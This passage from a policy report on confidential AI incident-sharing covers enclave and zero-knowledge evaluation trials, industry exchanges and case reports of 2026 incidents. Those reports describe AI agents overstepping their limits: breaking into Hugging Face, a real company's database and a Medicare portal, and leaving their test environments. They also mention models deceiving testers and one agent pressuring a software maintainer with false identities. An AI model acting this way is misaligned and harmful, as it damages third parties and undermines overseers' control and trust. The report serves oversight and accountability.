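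| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic output | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost, mainly because it needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues say that the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but this ratio matches the ordinary four-core machine. Based on the prices in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The enclave would take about 15 hours to produce 100,000 tokens, compared with about eight minutes for the GPU.

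They expect GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, still far above Nvidia's figure of under 5%, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Neither team measured the overhead of a GPU enclave, so an exchange budgeting for one should ask for a measurement.

To fit the model into the enclave, Schnabl and colleagues had to compress it by storing its weights less precisely. The compressed model got fewer general-knowledge questions right than the full model on the GPU. Their design allows a developer to audit the compressed version and sell the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed version came from the full one. That statement doesn't prove that the two behave alike. Their rates of toxic output were similar, but toxic answers to the 500 prompts were so rare that the test could easily have missed a real difference.

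The design also requires trust in the hardware maker, in this case Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' enclaves, so people can choose which result to believe. This makes a false result harder to pass off as genuine, but it puts copies of the weights and questions in more places, and one broken enclave is enough to leak them. Each added enclave therefore makes a leak more likely, unlike an extra holder in a 3-of-3 key scheme.

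### Forty-six minutes for one token

Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need to trust the chip maker. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used them to prove that a hidden model had really produced its published test results. They tried eight kinds of model, from simple regression to a small language model. These four show how the cost rises:

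| Model | Parameters | Time to make one proof | Time to check it | Size of the key needed to make proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 14 megabytes |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 megabytes |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 16 gigabytes |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 219 gigabytes |

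The language model has fewer parameters than the image generator but took about twenty times as long, because it performs more operations. It also needs a separate proof for every token it produces. Each proof takes about 46 minutes, so one machine would need about 16 days to prove the answers to 500 multiple-choice questions, with one token per answer. Several machines could produce the proofs in parallel, but each would need enough memory for the very large key.

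Checking a proof takes less than three seconds, so the developer does nearly all the computing. South and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce it by answering customers immediately and proving only the answers that somebody challenges. If a developer secretly used a different model for 1% of its answers, 100 random challenges would have a 63% chance of catching it at least once. Customers could also challenge answers that looked suspicious. Each challenge checks only one answer, though, and a developer that knew when challenges were likely could avoid switching models on those days.

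South and colleagues called their system extremely slow and said it could not yet handle frontier models. A year later, Schnabl and colleagues still described this approach as orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. The 2024 results are now mostly of historical interest, but they explain why more recent trials with large models rely on hardware.

### Asking questions of a company's own logs

The trials so far protected models and test questions. Incident records are messier, and the closest thing to a trial with AI companies' logs was a 2023 project that did not involve an incident. OpenMined worked with the French video platform Dailymotion, which wanted to let outside researchers study its recommendation algorithm without showing them its data.

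Dailymotion put its real records on a secure server and gave the researchers made-up ones to practise on. The researchers submitted code to test whether Dailymotion's algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal, ran the code and released the finding that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

Beers and Toner say that this arrangement made extensive legal review unnecessary because the researchers never saw the data. That is encouraging for an exchange where developers keep their own logs. But Dailymotion chose what to upload and could have refused the question. The answer was also comfortable for the company, and a developer that had just had an embarrassing incident would have more reason to refuse.

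### Counting losses from cyberattacks

MIT's SCRAM is the closest of the trials to incident reporting, because companies used it to pool figures about their own security failures. *SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) published the first results. Security Magazine reports seven participating firms and 50 incidents, while Dark Reading's *Multiparty Encryption Allows Companies to Solve Security-Data Conundrum* reports six firms and 49 incidents. Six firms is more likely, because *Mind the Gap* (Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues) also gives that number, and Taylor Reynolds worked on the original study.

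The firms had average annual revenues of $24 billion, according to Security Magazine. Each reported its incidents, what they cost and which security measures had failed. The joint figures showed that failures in central log management, which lets security staff search all of a company's records in one place, were associated with almost $6 million in losses. According to MIT's *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*, the three costliest failures each accounted for more than $1 million. The firms could see where the group was losing money, which none of them could have worked out from its own incidents alone.

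The same software later processed data from two other groups. Weitzner's lecture slides, *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (2024), describe a survey of municipal security with 84 responses. Reynolds and colleagues then collected data from 25 large American companies in one industry, all members of an unnamed information-sharing organisation.

Each of the 25 firms rated how well it had put 22 security measures in place. It also reported incidents that had cost it more than $5,000 between January 2021 and June 2023, and could attribute each one to as many as five failed measures. The system divided the loss equally among them, so if an incident cost $100,000 and the firm named four measures, each was assigned $25,000. Equal shares are easy to add up, but the failure of one measure may have caused nearly all of the loss.

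Reynolds and colleagues used the group's figures to help each firm estimate its own risk. They multiplied the chance of an incident in a year by the average loss, then adjusted for how the firm's security compared with that of its peers. In one of Weitzner's examples, a municipality has a 1.6% chance of an incident each year and an average loss of $157,688, so its expected loss is about $2,523 a year. If its security is 30% worse than average, the expected loss rises to about $11,980. The estimate relies on similar organisations facing similar threats, which may be less true of AI developers with very different products.

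Nobody could look at an individual firm's answers, so the researchers could not clean the data in the usual way. The software ran a check before each upload, but a figure that was wrong but plausible would still pass. Reynolds and colleagues accept that the loss estimates are less precise as a result.

The researchers also asked for many totals. They list 161 figures produced from the 25 firms' data, including counts of how many firms chose each rating for each measure. Somebody could compare each of these figures with the rest. Reynolds and colleagues kept the industry organisation's name secret because the results were sensitive, which suggests that they did not regard the totals as harmless, even after the encryption had worked as intended.

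### A decade of pay data in Boston

The best evidence of repeated use comes from outside AI. The Boston Women's Workforce Council wanted to measure the city's gender pay gap. Employers were reluctant to hand over salary figures, and at first no outside body would accept the risk of holding them, according to Lapets, Jansen and colleagues in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*.

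Boston University built a system that employers could use in a web browser. Each employer's browser hides its figures by adding random numbers to them. The university receives the hidden figures, and the Council receives the random numbers in a form the university can't read. The university adds up the hidden figures, and the Council subtracts the total of the random numbers to get the true total.

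The system ran in 2015, 2016 and 2017. The first published report covered 112,600 employees, among whom women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned, according to Brown's *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*. The 2017 round covered 166,705 employees at 114 companies, about 16% of the Greater Boston workforce. Lapets and colleagues report that for every dollar a white man earned, white women earned 75 cents, Asian women 71, Black women 52 and Hispanic women 49.

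The Council has continued to collect data, and in 2023 it announced a 30% fall in the gender pay gap, according to Boston University's *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023). More than 200 employers have joined, and the system now adds a little noise to make it harder to identify anyone from the results, according to Boston University's *How BU’s Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable*. The noise hardly affects an average across so many employees, but it would have a larger effect on incident counts from a few developers.

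Massachusetts has since adopted the technology to collect wage data that employers must provide by law. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* explains that officials and researchers see only combined figures. A government can therefore make reporting compulsory without reading each company's report. Combined figures are enough for wage gaps because officials want to follow a trend. An AI regulator deciding whether a developer broke the law would still need that developer's report.

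The Boston system is also simpler than many theoretical designs. Only the university's server has to stay online, so employers can submit their data and leave. Lapets and colleagues say that being able to explain the method to people without technical training was critical to getting them to take part. AI developers have many engineers, but their lawyers and executives would also have to approve an exchange.

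The drawback of this simplicity is that the university and the Council could read every employer's figures if they combined what they held. The system therefore relies on both to follow the rules and not collude against the employers. Lapets and colleagues consider this reasonable because both want the project to succeed. It would be harder to defend if either were a competitor of the reporting companies or a regulator that could fine them.

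Mistakes are also hard to repair, because an error in one company's figures affects the total and nobody can see where it came from. Lapets and colleagues used a modified version in March 2018 to count how much nine companies spent with local minority-owned businesses. Despite training sessions beforehand, one company had trouble because the system couldn't accept a number above about 4.3 billion. The team recovered, but they warn that undoing a bad submission is often impossible. An AI exchange should at least let members replace their own entries before anyone calculates the total.

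### Cheating and written reports

The participants in all these trials were volunteers who wanted them to work, and several helped write the papers. No team reports asking anyone to try to steal the other side's questions, enter false losses or stop a computation halfway. Schnabl and colleagues considered attackers with access to the network or the machine when they designed their system, but left out attacks that only make it unavailable. An exchange would need to know about those too, because a developer might want to stop the total from being calculated.

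A more realistic trial could ask one participant to cheat. In an enclave test, the evaluator could add a few unique made-up prompts and later check the developer's newer models for signs of training on them. In a joint count, the organisers could give each firm an invented set of incidents and ask one firm to lie, then see whether the others noticed. Because the organisers would know the correct total, they could measure how much the lie distorted the count.

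The model under test may also misbehave. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help with dangerous tests, because a model that changed its own weights or its test environment would also change the enclave's hash, and the machine would halt. Their trial did not test this. They also explain in the same paper that an administrator with remote access could change an enclave's code after it had sent out its signed hash. A model that gained similar access might go undetected unless the software kept measuring itself during the test.

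The trials involving incidents or pay used numbers and fixed categories. SCRAM's firms could pick a failed security measure from a list of 22, but had no way to explain an unexpected chain of events. Nobody in these trials tried to match two written accounts of the same failure while keeping both secret.

In the 2026 enclave trial, Gemini read confidential text inside an enclave and produced answers that AVERI's staff then judged. The same equipment could let a model compare pairs of incident reports to see whether they describe the same incident. Researchers could start with old, public incidents, have different people describe each one in their own words, and count how many matches the model misses and how many false matches it reports.

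## Observation: the exchanges AI organisations run or propose

Outside the trials, some AI organisations already share records with each other, and several more have published plans to. According to their organisers, these arrangements rely on contracts between peers or on one body that reads the reports, and none of them splits a key or computes a joint answer.

| Exchange | Who takes part | Position in late 2026 | Closest of the five designs |
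|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six large developers | Running since March 2025 | Peers |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | An alliance of more than 120 organisations drafted it | Draft, open for comment | Central body |
| Cross-testing | OpenAI and Anthropic | Tried in 2025, binding agreement under negotiation | Peers |
| Government institutes | Members of an international network | Each decides what to share | Peers |
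| Industry standards body | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Planned | Central body, if it collects reports |
| US information-sharing centre for AI | Companies and government | The US government called for it in 2025 | Central body |
| Singapore's pilot | Any willing country | Proposed in October 2026 | Undecided |

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and part of its job from the start was to set up secure ways of sharing information about AI risks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what competitors could tell each other. All its member firms signed the agreement in March 2025. Sharing is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

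- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws in a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) or corrupted training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and what technical traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computers or acting autonomously.

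Incidents have no category of their own. If a member's agent broke out of a test environment, the failed safeguard would fit the first category and the agent's skill might fit the third. The member could still choose not to share either.

Recipients may use what they learn for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, they may build tests from it, strengthen their safeguards, prepare for incidents or check their own systems for the same vulnerability. They may also generate training data from it, provided the aim is to close a known safety gap. This limit would be hard to police. Suppose A warns B that a certain kind of training made its model much better at finding software flaws. B may use the warning to design a test, but its engineers now also know that the training works. The Forum has not explained how A would find out if they used that knowledge to make their own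 model more capable.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used its information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity questions that could have a legitimate or harmful purpose. Its May 2026 brief claims that the sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

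All this evidence that sharing helps comes from the Forum itself. It has not published how many items members shared, how many members contributed or how quickly a warning reached the others, and it gives no example of a flaw that one company fixed because another had reported it. It could publish some of this at little risk, because the number of jailbreaks that six companies exchanged in a quarter is much less sensitive than the number of times their agents escaped.

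The Forum also hasn't published the technical design. It mentions "legal and technical infrastructure" that keeps exchanges confidential, but outsiders can't tell whether Forum staff can read the material or whether every item goes to all six members. Members are sharing as peers if they send reports directly to each other, but if the reports pass through a server the Forum can read, the Forum is also a custodian.

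The agreement applied only to members at first, so other organisations have to wait. The February update announces a pilot with outsiders, starting with other frontier AI companies. Hugging Face turned out to need a warning more than most organisations, but it would not have been an obvious candidate for the pilot.

### A common enemy

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum's exchange to detect competitors, mainly Chinese ones, that were copying their models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The competitors were using distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers and often costs much less than starting from scratch. Developers routinely distil their own models, but these three forbid outsiders to do so without permission. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part.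 Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, and most of the details come from unnamed people familiar with the matter.

Distillation is a fairly easy subject for competitors to share information about. The culprit is an outsider, all three companies are victims, and reporting an attempt doesn't require anyone to admit a serious mistake. The companies also have a financial reason to cooperate, since one of the unnamed sources said US officials had estimated the loss to American developers at billions of dollars in profit a year. None of this applies when a developer reports that its own agent attacked a stranger, so cooperation against distillation is only weak evidence that members would report their own failures.

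Copying is also well suited to private set intersection. The companies could use it to compare the network addresses or payment details behind suspicious accounts. The Forum has not said whether they do this or send each other lists.

### The draft Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most detailed plan for sharing incidents comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance. The alliance formed on 27 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The alliance published its draft rules for SAFE on 4 August. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting.

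Under the draft, as Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes it, members would have to report when an AI system:

- accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

They would also report certain near misses, because none of the three triggers requires damage. In the invented incident, A would have to report that its agent had entered the logistics company's servers even if the agent had only looked around.

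A's intentions would not matter either. A developer that thought its agent was attacking a simulation would still have to report that the target was real. The rule is sensible because that mistake had just happened. Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that three of its models had attacked targets during evaluations that a configuration error had left connected to the internet.

The draft has four deadlines:

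| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify the affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, "when appropriate" | 30 days |
| Report on what has been fixed | 90 days |

Staggering the steps addresses one of the Forum's complaints, that reporting rules require an explanation before anyone has had time to find the cause. The victim is told first, and the public account can wait a month. But the phrase "when appropriate" could weaken the third deadline considerably. A developer facing a lawsuit will rarely think publication is appropriate, so the final rules need to specify who decides.

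Members would also have to preserve the evidence, including prompts, tool calls, credentials and records of what the agent did. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compared the harness (the software that runs an agent and connects it to its tools) to an aircraft's flight recorder, and wants security experts to be able to examine it after an accident. That would give them the logs. SAFE could instead let the developer keep the logs and have investigators submit questions, as OpenMined did with Dailymotion, although the developer could then refuse to answer.

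The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents neutrality as a central principle. No single company or part of the industry would control the findings, and the same rules would apply to open and proprietary systems. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". Companies will want to know what those observers can see, because a regulator can learn about a violation even without a vote.

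SAFE would still be a central body that receives reports, analyses them, alerts those affected and publishes recommendations. Neutral governance affects how SAFE would use the reports, but SAFE would still have all of a custodian's powers over them. The draft includes the maxim that "trust is not a security control", yet members would have to trust SAFE with their confidential reports.

There is a good argument for letting somebody read the reports. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that when an agent uses access it shouldn't have, there is often no patch to issue and no signature to match. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. Automatic comparison would be of little use in such cases.

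In its first week or so, the alliance grew from about two dozen founding members to more than 120 organisations, including BlackRock, Capital One, Intel and Visa. Amazon and Microsoft, which also belong to the Forum, contributed software. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the companies with the most to report, had not joined by 4 August.

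SAFE offers companies no formal safe harbour, meaning legal protection when they disclose their own failures. In early September 2026, the website hosting the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. Membership of the alliance therefore shows interest in the idea but does not commit its 120 member organisations to reporting anything.

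### Testing each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a narrower kind of exchange by testing each other's models. According to a brief summary by Mint, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken a rule, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm. Each company's testers could therefore show a weakness in the other's models, although the summary gives no indication of how large the differences were.

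In September 2026, Mint relayed a report by The Information that the two companies were negotiating a legally binding agreement to do this again. Each would get access to the other's commercial models through an API, the interface that paying customers' software uses, and neither would keep data from the tests.

No third party would hold the results, so this is sharing among peers. Unlike with a report, the recipient can see the failure for itself instead of relying on somebody else's account. But each company would have to rely on the other's promise to delete its test questions, unless they used an enclave, as in the 2026 trial with Gemini.

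The agreement would also fail to reveal a dangerous ability before a model's release, because it covers commercially available models. Testing through an API shows how a model responds, but little about how its developer sets up agents or isolates internal experiments, such as the test in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving independent evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI has promised to match that access. The evaluators could examine internal systems as well as finished models, but each would be another party able to read almost everything.

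### Sharing between governments

The British and American AI institutes belong to an international network of similar bodies. Both are in countries with frontier developers, so they have more opportunity than most members to test models before release. They therefore have more test results to share than they are likely to receive.

A result from an unreleased model belongs partly to the developer that provided access. If Britain's institute passes such a result to nine others, ten government institutes hold copies, and the developer may have a contract with only one of them. Although the institutes are peers, the developer sees the first institute as a custodian that has chosen to release its record, and may provide less access next time.

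An institute can sometimes publish its findings. In August 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had found "sustained, potentially harmful activity" by OpenAI and Anthropic models against real people and organisations. A public report reaches everybody at once, and nobody has to decide who may read it, but it has to leave out anything an attacker could use.

On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small pilot in which countries would exchange AI incident reports. He was speaking at an online meeting of leaders from 22 countries and the European Commission. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, participants would first agree on a common set of incident categories and on what information to share, then explore how to collect and exchange it securely.

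Wong pointed out that most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see serious failures and near misses. Many of these would not trigger existing reporting rules. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* explains that participation in the pilot he proposed would be voluntary and that small groups of countries from different regions would take the lead. *前沿AI具风险 黄循财总理建议各国开展事故通报试点计划*, in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, adds that the pilot would respect legitimate security concerns and commercially sensitive information.

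The pilot could become any of the five designs. A joint count would be a natural first test of the common categories, because countries that would never give each other their files might agree to reveal a total. But a total would not show what went wrong, which is what Wong most wants countries to learn.

### Bodies that do not exist yet

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body for AI safety without government oversight, and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A body that only writes standards would not need incident reports, but it could help an exchange by agreeing on definitions and a common form. If it also collected reports, it would be a central custodian influenced by the companies whose failures it recorded, and outsiders would have good reason to ask what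 it was withholding.

The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, partly to help companies detect distillation. Gekker and colleagues borrow the same model from finance and energy.

The US Treasury's Gold Eagle is a related clearinghouse that brings companies and operators of critical infrastructure together with government agencies to find and patch vulnerabilities quickly, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). A could reasonably send it the first page of its report, which names the flawed download tool, but A's account of why the agent looked for a way out would be less useful to it.

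### Why companies hold back

Suppose that each of six developers has one useful report a year. By filing it, the sender loses 2 units in staff time and embarrassment, and each of the other five gains 1 unit. If everybody files, each developer gains 5, loses 2 and ends up 3 ahead. But a developer receives the others' reports whether or not it files, so it is always 2 units better off not filing. If all six reason this way, nobody files and nobody gains anything.

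Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) analysed this problem for computer security in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*. In their model, a company that receives information from others can reach the same level of security for less money, so sharing can benefit everybody. But each company then spends less on its own security, so overall security may rise or fall, depending on whether the shared information makes up for the reduced spending. Without some incentive to keep sharing, each company tries to benefit from the others' efforts without contributing, and the arrangement breaks down.

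Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) are more optimistic in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, companies also compete for customers, but a company that shares more has reason to spend more on security, and vice versa. Sharing is worth more when the companies' products are close substitutes, and larger companies gain more from it.

Frontier AI developers are large and sell similar products, so under the second model they should find sharing worthwhile. The Forum's agreement fits that prediction, but it would also fit if members had signed mainly for show, and it's difficult to tell which is true without figures on how much they share. Both models are also about protecting computer systems, and were not built for a developer whose report might lead to new rules for its own product.

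An exchange could discourage free-riding by excluding members that never contribute, but it would have to know who contributes, which conflicts with anonymity. If an intermediary deletes the senders' names, the exchange cannot distinguish a member that has filed nothing in three years from one that has filed ten reports. The exchange could issue an anonymous token for each report and require members to show one every year, but a company could earn its token with a trivial report. To prevent this, somebody would have to read the reports and judge whether they were useful.

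Reducing the burden of filing also helps. In the example, lowering it from 2 to 0.5 makes the temptation to keep quiet much smaller but doesn't remove it. Much of this burden is the risk of what others might do with the report. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing loses its value quickly if participants fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or giving competitors an advantage.

Competition law adds a risk even if nobody misuses the report. Suppose A tells B that it is holding back a model because the model can carry out cyberattacks. From this safety warning, B also learns that a rival product will be late. If B then delays its own model, an antitrust lawyer could ask whether the two had agreed to slow down.

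The companies' behaviour suggests that the antitrust worry is real. Hindustan Times' sources said in April 2026 that sharing about distillation remained limited because the companies weren't sure what antitrust guidance allowed. Two months earlier, the Forum had reported that its legal and technical infrastructure ensured compliance with antitrust law. Both may be true if the lawyers had approved only narrow categories of safety information and it was unclear whether these covered distillation, which is a commercial problem as well as a security one. Mint notes that cross-testing between OpenAI and Anthropic could attract attention from competition regulators.

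Private set intersection could help a little here, because companies could find a match without revealing any business plans. It wouldn't settle what they were then allowed to do together.

### What the US law protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 deals with several of these risks for ordinary cybersecurity. It covers companies that voluntarily share "cyber threat indicators", such as the technical traces of an attack, and "defensive measures" against them. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the main protections:

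- Companies can exchange this information with each other without antitrust liability.
- They are protected from liability for monitoring their own systems for cybersecurity purposes and for disclosing personal information related to a threat.
- Journalists and others can't obtain the shared information through freedom of information laws.
- Sharing information does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection.
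- Federal agencies may use what they receive only for cybersecurity purposes.

The Act also overrides conflicting state laws. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes this as critical to companies' confidence that sharing won't lead to expensive litigation.

The cyber information-sharing law only partly fits AI. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks, thinks there is a good argument that the law's existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. But he also says in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the law would benefit from definitions for things like distillation attacks.

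The Act also protects a company only for sharing information about an event, not for the event itself. If A's agent damages the logistics company's servers, the logistics company can still claim compensation from A, even if A sends a warning to B.

Congress has repeatedly renewed the law for short periods. It expired at the end of September 2025, and in November Congress revived it until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again briefly before Congress extended it, retroactively, to 30 September 2026. A temporary spending law then extended it to 11 December 2026.

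Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long-term renewal of the Act. He wants the law to ban the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would avoid this obstacle. Section 1706 of the bill would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

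By 3 December 2026, Congress had not renewed the Act beyond 11 December. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reported that Senate majority leader John Thune began the procedure on 3 December for a large package that might include both government funding and the defence bill, but the text was not ready. The White House budget office was preparing for another temporary spending law that would run until 31 March, according to *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (Akin, 2026). Earlier temporary laws extended the Act, so this one might too. Democrats will have majorities in the new Congress from January, and Paul will presumably lose his chairmanship then.

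The interruptions seem to have done less damage than industry groups feared. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* found that the autumn 2025 lapse apparently had limited effects on sharing. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen much change either, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. Established groups can fall back on existing contracts, contacts and habits. SAFE and the other planned AI exchanges would have none of these when they tried to persuade companies to send a first report.

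## Case reports: how news of the 2026 incidents travelled, and what the law required

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in March 2025 to share vulnerabilities and threats. In 2026, all four disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and the testing firm Irregular don't mention the Forum's agreement in their published accounts of the incidents. The news travelled through blog posts, e-mails and newspaper reports instead.

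Before anyone else can learn from an incident, the developer has to notice what its model did. It then has to tell the people affected and publish an account. Each step can cause a delay, and a better exchange would shorten only some of those delays.

### Hugging Face: the victim announced it first

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had detected the attack itself but did not name OpenAI as the culprit, according to Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. On 21 July, the two companies issued a joint statement confirming that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI's August report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, dates the attack to 11–13 July and says OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

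For several days, Hugging Face had evidence of a break-in but had not identified the culprit, while OpenAI had the culprit's logs but did not know about the break-in. OpenAI went public a day after making the connection, so the delay arose because it had not connected the two sooner, not because it was unwilling to disclose the incident.

Private set intersection might have helped by letting Hugging Face compare the attacker's network addresses with those each developer's agents had used. But developers would have needed to keep a list of those addresses, and somebody would have needed to suspect that the attack came from a developer's test.

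### One testing firm, four developers

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into real systems, and three organisations were affected. All six involved a test environment run by Irregular, the firm that employs some of Gekker's co-authors.

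The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of text inside a simulated company. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two firms had left them connected. In the most serious case, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude broke into the real company, took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data.

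The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July, notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. It had still not reached one of the three organisations, and the other two had not detected the incidents on their own.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that such runs are hard to find because the tests consist of attacks, so nearly everything in the logs looks suspicious. The models also tended to go astray late, often after hundreds of steps. This is a reasonable explanation for missing the runs in the transcripts, but a weaker one for missing network traffic that should not have existed. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asks whether anyone at either firm saw unexpected outbound traffic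 before 23 July, and complains that Anthropic's earlier reply did not address the question.

Irregular then warned its other customers. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular told it on 29 July that OpenAI models had exploited a real website in the same way. OpenAI's disclosure of one incident had therefore led, through two other companies, to the discovery of another eight days later. OpenAI disclosed this one on 4 August.

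Google took longer to disclose its incidents. Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing a password and twice with login details it found in public online records. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. Irregular had told the developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection before the review that began on 23 July. So unless Google had spotted the problem on its own, it learned of it between 23 and 31 July and waited at least seven weeks to tell the public.

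Google says it made sure the three companies knew about the incidents, but it has not said when. It argued that it did not need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Gemini stopped in each case, but only after it had gained access. Other evaluators could also have used the news that the same mistake had affected a fourth developer. That news was not shared before July because the incidents had not been detected, and after that because of unwillingness to disclose them.

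Irregular was in a similar position to a central custodian. Because it ran everyone's tests, it could see that several developers' incidents had one cause, and it warned them within days. But it delayed its own public account until its customers had commented, "out of respect for their respective processes". The Record noted that the account omitted the number of incidents. Outsiders had to work out what had happened from the separate announcements developers made between 30 July and 18 September.

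The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem at the same time, but its live monitoring found it in three days, whereas Anthropic's review of old transcripts found incidents that were up to almost four months old. The Institute began an evaluation on 25 July with internet access deliberately switched on. On 28 July, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The Institute told OpenAI on 3 August and published its findings the next day. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, agents had acted without authorisation in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused.

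### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI gave an internal agent the task of researching public spending on medicine in Australia. When one health agency's website refused it non-public data, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia. The portal held figures on health spending and no personal records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government e-mails and text messages:

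- **19 June:** The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach during its review of old test and training runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI e-mails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** Staff find the e-mail during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
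- **15 September:** They confirm the flaw, rate its impact as low, tell Australia's digital intelligence agency and take the portal offline.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear about it.
- **24 September:** The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public after a call with Sam Altman.

Albanese said the breach happened on 18 July, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), but the government's documents date it to June.

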